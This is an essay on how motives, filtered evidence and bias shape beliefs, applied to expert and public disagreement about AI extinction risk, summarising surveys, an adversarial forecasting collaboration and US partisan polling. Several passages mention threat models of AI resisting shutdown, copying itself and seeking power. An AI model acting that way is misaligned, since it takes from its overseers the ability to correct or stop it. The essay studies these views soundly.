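Katia Vavova's paper "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) distinguishes the pill case from the Oxford case with the principle that a person should lower her confidence in a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. "Independent" means that she has to set aside the belief and her reasons for it. The woman who took the pill can't reply that it luckily gave her the right answer, because she would be relying on the belief that the pill gave her. With that belief set aside, she has good reason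 to distrust any belief about Waterloo that came from a pill. Cohen learned that he would have thought otherwise at Harvard, but that doesn't show that Oxford led him astray. To have reason to lower his confidence, he would need something more, such as evidence that his tutors had misrepresented Quine.

By this principle, the engineer doesn't have to change her mind merely because she would worry more if she worked somewhere else. But if she learns that staff at companies like hers have often missed serious faults that outsiders predicted from the same evidence, she has an independent reason to think she is mistaken. She can't dismiss this finding by repeating her argument about gradual improvement, because the finding calls that argument into question.

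### Does this undermine every belief?

Lewis asked the Freudians and Marxists whether all thoughts are tainted at the source or only some. If all are, Freudian and Marxist thoughts are tainted too, so the criticism undermines their own theories. They could reply that a tainted thought can still be true, but then the taint doesn't refute their opponents either. If only some thoughts are tainted, somebody has to find out which, and Lewis thought the only way was to check the arguments.

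The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that any influence unrelated to a belief's truth discredits the belief. Everyone gets their language, teachers and standards of evidence partly by accident, so this rule would discredit every belief, including belief in the rule. Requiring people to give up any belief whose reliability they can't establish independently is no better, because nobody can show that their reasoning in general is reliable without using some of it. Vavova's principle avoids the problem because it requires a positive reason to expect a mistake, not just the possibility of one. A critic who cites the companies' record of missed faults relies on ordinary memory and counting, which his criticism gives no reason to doubt.

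The principle is less satisfying when someone challenges a very large set of beliefs at once. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped people's moral beliefs to help them survive, whether or not the beliefs were true. If a person responds by setting aside everything she believes about morality, she can no longer tell whether evolution pushed her towards the moral truth or away from it. Vavova concludes that she therefore has no good reason to think she is mistaken. A sceptic would reply that if she can't check her moral beliefs, she isn't entitled to be confident in them either. Vavova and the sceptic disagree about who has to prove their case, and learning more about evolution wouldn't settle that.

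Lewis went further. He held that a belief is worthless if causes alone can account for it, and argued from this that human reason must come from something outside nature. In 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticized a later version of this argument, replying that a cause can be non-rational, meaning that it is not a reason, without making the belief irrational. A pocket calculator's answers have only physical causes, and people rightly trust them. If Davidson was right that a reason can itself be a cause, Lewis's contrast between reasons and causes fails as well. His bank example still holds, because it requires only that somebody can check the sum.

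### What a selected argument is worth

People often can't check all the evidence on a question because they see only what a speaker chose to show them, which is called filtered evidence. The speaker's motive matters even if every statement is true, because it affects what the speaker leaves out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, explained the problem with a story about an auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various imperfect signs indicate which box it is. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers his services to whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability. Yudkowsky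 is one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction, so his opponents could ask whether he chose his own conclusion before his arguments for it.

If the boxes had carried different signs, the inquirer would have written a different conclusion. The arguer would have changed his only if the other owner had paid more, so his conclusion is evidence about which owner paid more. Yudkowsky meant this mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. A driver who doesn't want to pay for new brakes can collect reasons why the squealing is harmless, but he is following the rule "never repair anything expensive", and his safety depends on whether that rule is good.

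However, the box does have a blue stamp, and diamonds tend to come in boxes with blue stamps. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky's next essay, considers what a listener should conclude from facts that are true but selected. Suppose a coin is biased to land on one side two-thirds of the time, and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If she had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, making them 8 to 1. If her rule was to report every head and nothing else, the same true report implies that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so they become 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

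Arguments can be treated in the same way. Suppose a given argument for a claim looks sound with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A reader who thinks the claim 10% probable asks an impartial source to pick one argument without knowing how it will turn out, and it looks sound:

Likelihood ratio = 0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.7

Her odds rise from 1/9 to about 0.3, which is a probability of about 23%.

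Now suppose that an advocate goes through ten independent arguments and shows her one that looks sound. All she learns is that at least one of the ten did. The probability that all ten would fail is 0.2¹⁰ if the claim is true, or about one in ten million, and 0.7¹⁰ if it is false, or about 3%. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

(1 − 0.2¹⁰) / (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 1.03

Her probability stays close to 10%, because the advocate would almost certainly have found something to show her either way. She usually has to guess how many arguments he tried, and her probability depends heavily on that guess.

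| Arguments the advocate tried | Likelihood ratio of the one he shows | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 10% |

An advocate's argument is much stronger evidence when false claims rarely have arguments of that kind. Suppose each argument had only a 1% chance of looking sound if the claim were false. An advocate who tried ten and presented the one that looked sound would still raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 10% to about 54%. So a proof from a biased mathematician is nearly as good as one from anybody else, while a suggestive analogy from a biased commentator is very weak evidence.

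A selected argument can count against the claim it supports. If the reader knows that the advocate shows every argument that looks sound, and he produces only one, she can infer that the other nine failed, and the claim's probability falls below one in 200,000. An essay on Gwern Branwen's website, *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, uses similar reasoning to defend people who show a backfire effect. Someone who expects to hear the best argument against her view and hears a poor one can reasonably become more confident. Wood and Porter found that backfire effects are rare, but a backfire effect isn't necessarily irrational.

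### When the reader can check everything

If the reader can examine all ten arguments, she no longer needs to know the advocate's motive. When k of them look sound, her odds are:

new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 0.3)ᵏ × (0.2 / 0.7)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| Arguments that look sound | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3% |
| 6 of 10 | 21% |
| 7 of 10 | 71% |
| 8 of 10 | 96% |

The formula has no term for who collected the arguments or why. If eight look sound, she should be 96% sure, even if somebody paid the advocate to find them. Lewis's bank balance example illustrates the same point with a sum instead of probabilities.

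Yudkowsky makes the corresponding point about expertise in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). A famous geologist and a 14-year-old delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener who has heard only the statements should trust the geologist much more. If both then present full technical cases, and the cases are equally good and their references check out, most of the geologist's advantage disappears. In symbols:

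P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument)

The left side is the probability of the claim given the argument and who made it, and the right side leaves out the speaker. The equation holds only if the listener can follow the argument, and even then only approximately. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know about opposing evidence, and that judging one step of an argument may take thirty years of experience.

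Motives likewise still matter somewhat, because members of the public can't inspect the engineer's internal test results, and much of what convinced her may be small observations she never wrote down. The ten arguments in the calculation were also independent, whereas real ones often share a premise. If four arguments about AI all rest on the same forecast, a reader who multiplies four likelihood ratios counts that forecast four times.

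Yudkowsky warns against using any of this to ignore unwelcome arguments. Somebody who has followed a dispute for years probably already knows the best arguments for her own side. When an opponent shows her a selected fact, she has no reason to suppose that he is hiding facts in her favour that she hasn't seen, so she should give it close to its full weight as evidence. A newcomer who has heard only one side has much more reason to discount a selected fact.

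### When one side has more reason to write

Courts handle filtered evidence by hearing two biased sides. If the advocate shows every argument that looks sound and an opponent shows every one that fails, the judge sees all ten. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but less good for questions with many sides. This method also requires an opponent, and no one is obliged to act as one in a public debate.

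Only some beliefs give people a reason to argue for them. Someone who thinks that a technology could kill everyone has a strong reason to write about it, raise money and answer objections. Someone who finds the danger implausible usually spends their time on other things. The few who do write against the idea often have another motive, such as disliking the people who believe it, which may make their articles hostile or careless.

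Suppose 100 people believe in a danger and 100 don't, and both groups are equally able and have equally good reasons. Forty of the believers write careful articles and ten write angry ones. Only two of the sceptics write careful articles, and eight write angry ones. A reader will find that 80% of the warnings are careful, compared with 20% of the replies. If she would have seen the same contrast whether or not the danger was real, its likelihood ratio is 1, and she would be mistaken to conclude from it that the warnings have more evidence behind them. Comparing only the best articles doesn't solve the problem. If all 42 careful writers are equally good, the best article will come from a believer about 95% of the time, because believers made more attempts.

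The size of this gap doesn't show which side is right. The scientists and campaigners who warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer had more reason to speak up than most doubters, and they were correct. Money can also close or reverse the gap, as when fossil-fuel companies funded doubts about climate change. People worried about AI have long had more reason to write about extinction than people who find the idea implausible, but strict regulation would now give AI companies a financial reason to fund the opposite case. A reader can partly correct for the imbalance by asking how strong the neglected side's case would be if as many people had worked on it. A better but more expensive remedy is to pay capable people, chosen without regard to their opinions, to study the question.

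## Why do AI experts disagree about catastrophe?

Experts disagree about AI risk as widely as anyone, so a reader who can't check the arguments can't easily rely on them instead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it below 1%. Both know the technology well, so that knowledge can't be enough to settle the question. Some worried researchers suspect that the sceptics have never come across the arguments for worrying.

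### Have the sceptics heard the arguments?

Field (2025) investigated this suspicion in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and his results cover 111 people. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (about ten people) were safety researchers.

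Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The other cluster, "uncontrollable agent", is the view that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

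| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The clusters overlap. Among participants, 43% said that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some must have agreed with both statements.

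Field also asked how well participants knew certain terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or only heard the name. The better people knew the term, the less they thought catastrophic risks were overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AIs more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

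Worrying about AI could also lead people to learn the terms, since it gives them a reason to read about safety and perhaps to make a career of it. Most of the survey's safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the study. The correlation is so weak that ten worried people who know all the terms could produce much of it, even if the terms made no difference to anyone else. Similarly, people who know theological terms are probably more likely to believe in God, but few atheists would accept that as evidence that they need to read more theology.

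People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most participants barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to what the phrase means.

Motive is another possible explanation. An engineer may avoid literature that makes her job look dangerous, and a safety researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous may read mostly that literature. But the survey results don't fit a simple explanation based on salaries. People in industry were somewhat more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, yet they were less confident that people could switch off an AI and had a better opinion of safety work. These differences are small, and only about 18 participants worked in industry, so they could be due to chance.

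To test the ignorance explanation fairly, researchers would teach the arguments to randomly chosen people and see whether they became more worried. Field ran a small version of this test, randomly assigning each participant one of four texts: a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; an older warning by Bill Joy about technology in general; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or, for comparison, a *WIRED* news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, and opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no text produced a statistically significant change.

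Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. The evidence for that is weak because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for learning a subject. The AI conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories worked by responding to the evidence each person gave, which none of these texts could do.

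### Which premises the two sides dispute

Experts who know an argument can still reject one of its premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which premises the two sides dispute. In a version of the paper dated September 2026, they analysed almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which came out between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast features long interviews with many guests from AI research and business.

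Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third model compared their work and produced a final version. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. After the models discarded conclusions that weren't about AI's risks, 1,943 remained, typically with four to seven premises each.

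In 76% of cases the argument relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated. The models filled in these premises on the assumption that the guest meant the argument to make sense. Yampolskiy, for example, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. His argument also needs the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, which he didn't state. Guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, but only 9% of their factual claims.

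To study existential risk, Koçak and colleagues had the models pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The models then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

LeCun argued in his interview, much as the engineer does, that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures along the way. For instance, he said that people's own AI assistants would block an AI built to manipulate them, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argued in a different episode that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually and whether people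 could recover from a failure.

The other pairs showed a similar pattern. If speakers were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise, in disputes about existential risk | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
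| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

In disputes about AI companions, guests seemed to disagree more about values and about what counts as a genuine relationship, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the models' later classification of disagreements. A podcast focused on science and technology may also bring out fewer disagreements about values than a parliamentary debate would.

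Koçak and colleagues say that they analysed guests' stated reasons, which need not be the reasons that produced their opinions, and they make no claim about why anyone argued as they did. This is the study's most important limit. The engineer's argument about gradual improvement would look the same in their data whether it had convinced her or she had made it up at dinner. Using models to fill in missing premises makes the problem worse, because the method treats every argument as coherent and so makes rationalizations look more coherent than they were.

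People's values can also affect their forecasts without appearing as premises in their arguments. Someone who loves technical progress may expect it to go well for that reason, but argue only about how fast it will happen. So it is useful to know that the two sides disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, but motivated reasoning could produce the same pattern.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute arranged for people who disagreed about AI risk to spend eight weeks answering each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

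The institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts in relevant fields. In a 2022 tournament, all eleven sceptics had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

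The organizers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and arranged sessions where they could question experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarize the opponent's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

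| Median probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

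Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for these sceptics' views. They had spent weeks on the arguments and could summarize them well, yet they still put the risk about 170 times lower than their opponents did. But the organizers had picked people who already held firm, opposing views. An ordinary machine-learning researcher who has never thought about the subject might be easier to persuade.

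Participants and organizers also came up with about 250 possible cruxes, concentrating on ones that would have an answer by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger question. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

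This figure is low partly because it is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how probable they are. The report gives the example of a worried person at 25% who thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring result. That result would bring her down to 6.2%, and its absence would take her up to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average of the estimates she might end up with has to equal her present estimate, because if she expected to end up lower, she should lower it now. A result she considers unlikely therefore makes little difference to the average, even if it would almost end her worry.

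The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about whether alignment research would succeed. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see an AI seek power or make lethal technology easier to develop. Evidence about alignment research would do little to persuade someone who was waiting for such a demonstration.

The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics put the chance of disaster over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%, where disasters included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The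 median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached most continents. Each side could accept the other's observation and still think it was the wrong comparison. They may not be able to settle which comparison to use from information about AI alone.

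The institute has since scored the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress, so neither group's record is a good reason to trust that group over the other.

### Can small biases add up?

Herd argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that experts can disagree this much because small biases compound. He says bias can affect how a person frames a question, what she reads, how she judges it and what she remembers. It can then affect her again through the people she trusts, who have their own biases. If most of these biases push in the same direction, their effects multiply.

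He illustrates framing with two analyses from 2022. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, listed six conditions that must all hold for disaster to happen. These include people developing advanced AI, giving it dangerous amounts of power and failing to correct its misaligned goals, and the AI seeking power and causing a catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated a probability for each condition, multiplied them, and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, instead listed what must go right to avoid disaster. Someone has to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organization that builds the AI has to use it well, and world conditions have to allow that to work. Soares put the chance of disaster above 90%.

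The choice of list matters a lot to anyone who is unsure and avoids extreme numbers. If she gives every condition a 50% chance given the ones before it, she gets:

Carlsmith's list: 0.5⁶ ≈ 2% chance of disaster

Soares's list: 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88% chance of disaster

Both lists describe the same future, so at least one set of guesses must be wrong, and she should work through both until they agree. Herd says he can do this, but only with effort. He doesn't think Carlsmith or Soares is stuck in one framing, and both gave detailed reasons for their numbers. Expectations might also influence the choice of framing, since a person who already expects disaster will probably find it more natural to list everything that has to go right.

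Herd then tries to estimate the total effect. He gives each stage a number for how much bias multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion, as the wish W did in the example of the engineer and her colleague. The table shows his figures for two kinds of people.

| | Average scientist | Typical study participant |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 |
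| Judging evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All four again, through other people | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Product | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Reduced because biases don't always agree | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| A belief that should be 50% becomes | 69% | 86% |

He acknowledges that these estimates are rough. No study has measured the combined effect, the framing numbers are guesses, and he got the social numbers mostly by assuming that other people's biases are about as large as one's own. Most of the estimated effect on the scientist comes from the framing and social stages, for which he has no direct measurements. Without them, his method would move the scientist from 50% to only about 56%, and the study participant to 66%.

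The numbers based on experiments have problems too. The 1.12 comes from studies in which people rated welcome evidence about 12% higher, but someone who rates a study 12% higher won't necessarily let it move their odds 12% further. Thaler's experiment with messages from unknown sources measured something closer to what Herd needs and found the equivalent of a factor of about 1.2, so Herd's 1.12 is at least plausible. The 1.9 comes from Hart's meta-analysis of what people choose to read. How far those choices move their beliefs depends on how strong the articles are and whether readers allow for having picked them.

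Multiplying the stages may also count the same bias twice. Taber and Lodge's students judged unwelcome arguments harshly partly because they remembered many objections, so a measurement of biased judgement already includes some of the effect of biased memory. But the bias might also apply again to each study a person reads. Ten studies with a factor of 1.12 each would multiply the odds by 3.1, far more than the factor Herd uses for judgement. His total could therefore be much too high or much too low.

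Even if Herd's numbers are right, they don't explain the whole gap between the forecasters. At the end of the project, the median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 200 times the median sceptic's. If two of Herd's average scientists should have the same odds but are biased in opposite directions, their odds would differ by a factor of about 5 (2.3 × 2.3). For two typical study participants, the factor would be about 44. Unless the forecasters were considerably more biased than that, something else must have contributed, and different assumptions about how fast the world changes could easily have done so. Framing might also matter more than Herd guessed, but a habit of framing every question the same way is hard to distinguish from a worldview.

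### Reasons, worldviews and motives

The best evidence that reasons affected these estimates is that three worried forecasters became less worried when governments began to respond. If a person expects disaster partly because she thinks society will ignore the danger, she should lower her estimate when society pays attention. The sceptics' request for demonstrations is weaker evidence, because it is easier to say what would change your mind than to change it.

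Worldview better explains why the sceptics learned their opponents' case and hardly changed their views. But people can have reasons for their worldview. A superforecaster may expect slow change because that assumption has worked well for him on hundreds of short-term questions. His worldview would then be an ordinary prior belief, whether or not it is a good guide to the next century. He may also be attached to it because his reputation depends on it, which would make it a prior commitment as well.

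Neither Field's correlation nor the premises that Koçak's group extracted can distinguish between these possibilities. One of the collaboration's results is just as ambiguous. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. But the engineer might also start to worry when her colleagues do because she wants to stay on good terms with them. Her estimate would rise either way, and Little's equivalence result implies that an observer who sees only her estimates can't tell which reason was responsible.

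The demonstrations that the sceptics asked for would be more revealing, because the sceptics described them in 2023, before anyone knew whether they would happen. If METR reports an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, a sceptic who was waiting for that evidence should raise his estimate of the risk. If he instead decides that the test no longer counts, it will be harder to believe that his estimate was low because he lacked evidence.

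## Why are American liberals now more worried about AI than conservatives?

Many ordinary Americans have changed their minds about AI over the past three years, unlike the forecasters, who hardly changed theirs after eight weeks of arguing about it. The change comes from liberals. The share of liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

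In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, "if at all", that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". A commenter in the online discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* objects that this wording probably biases the answers. Asking people how concerned they are could encourage them to report some concern, but the same wording would inflate the answers every year, so it can't easily explain a rise among liberals alone.

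### How the gap opened

A longer series of surveys uses a milder question. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of people in each party who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
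|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. The two parties were equally worried in June 2025, and a year later the share of people who were concerned was 7 points higher among Democrats. Most of the change since 2023 was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Conservatives therefore became more comfortable with AI in daily life without becoming less worried that it might end humanity.

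Other studies from 2025 also found small differences. In April, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. The gap was wider on strict government regulation, which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported. Eichen's group still described the parties as being of one mind, because party made no significant difference after they controlled for ideology, age, income and other characteristics. Controlling for ideology could hide part of the gap, since it is one of the main differences between Democrats and Republicans. But in October, the website Clearer Thinking also found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI.

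By September 2026, polls showed that Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans, though the size of the gap depended on the question. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). In the same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

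A Politico poll from 13–15 September found more worry about AI on the left than on the right. The research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, then sorted them by how they had voted in 2024. At least a moderate risk was seen by 72% on the left and 61% on the right. This 11-point gap was slightly smaller than the 14-point gap on pausing AI development, which 58% on the left and 44% on the right favoured. TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) nevertheless emphasizes how closely the two sides agreed, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* likewise sees little difference. The two sides did match on one answer, with 17% of each thinking destruction almost certain.

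### What each explanation predicts

Liberals may have become more worried about AI because of what politicians said, because of their own principles, or because of what AI and its makers did. Alternatively, few people may have changed their minds, and the liberals of 2026 may be partly different people from the liberals of 2023.

| Explanation | When answers should change | Whose answers should change |
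|---|---|---|
| Party cues | After party leaders take clear and opposite positions | Partisans who know those positions, in opposite directions |
| Ideology | When AI becomes a question about regulation and business | People with firm principles, whatever their leaders say |
| Events and warnings | Soon after the events | Anyone who hears about them and trusts the source |
| A change in who is liberal | As people adopt or drop the label | Nobody's, because only the membership of each group changes |

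The party-cue and ideology explanations both predict that the most liberal and most conservative people will change their views the most, because they follow politics more closely and tend to have firmer principles. Pew's finding about moderates fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

### Following Trump, or reacting against him

At first, the parties had no settled positions on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in three states. They found broad support in both parties and attributed it partly to the lack of established party cues.

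President Trump's administration favours deregulation, and he opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. The timing of the partisan split fits his return to office in 2025 fairly well. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024 but were far apart two years later. In the same Harris survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans.

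A Democratic cue that came early enough is harder to find. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in September 2026, but Pew had already recorded the rise among liberal Democrats in June. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that as late as December 2025, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position on whether Congress should block state AI laws. If liberals were responding to a cue, it was probably Trump's, and they reacted against it.

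Republicans have heard conflicting messages about AI from their leaders. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill, after 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, pushed for an AI "bill of rights" against Trump's wishes, and that the White House had a similar conflict with Republicans in Utah. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* finds that even Trump's supporters in Republican states prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies, though the institute campaigns on such issues and chose the messages it tested. The disagreement among Republican leaders may be why conservatives are as worried about extinction as they were in 2023.

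Many people had also not noticed a party line on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", more than on any other issue. So party cues probably did not move the whole public, but they could still have moved the minority who follow politics closely.

Even a liberal who became worried because of Trump might be responding to evidence rather than following a cue. If she thinks the danger depends on whether governments control AI companies, a president's refusal to control them is a reason to worry more. By the same reasoning, three of the worried forecasters lowered their estimates because governments had begun to pay attention. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the president was letting companies do whatever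 they want. She calls herself "kind of moderate" and doubts that Democrats would do better, so her complaint doesn't look like party loyalty.

### Principles about government and business

Liberals generally favour regulation more than conservatives do, including regulation of AI. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans wanted the government to review the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

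But liberals had the same principles in 2023, when they were less worried about AI than conservatives. Ideology can explain the reversal only if people now see AI differently. Perhaps conservatives once saw it as a product of liberal Silicon Valley, and liberals now see it as an industry favoured by a deregulating government. That is plausible, but it implies that politicians have much of the influence over which principle people apply.

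Democrats and Republicans disagree about business less than this account requires. In a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, the reverse of what the parties' usual principles would suggest. Liberals still believe in regulation in general, but they seem to doubt the people who would currently be doing it.

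A person's principles may affect how much she worries about AI through her more specific beliefs about what AI will do. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked roughly 6,000 American and Canadian adults how AI would affect prices, products and jobs. The answers fell into four patterns. People who expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers wanted policies that would delay or prevent job losses, while the optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs correlated with party preferences, but a single survey can't show whether people chose a party because of their beliefs or took the beliefs from their party.

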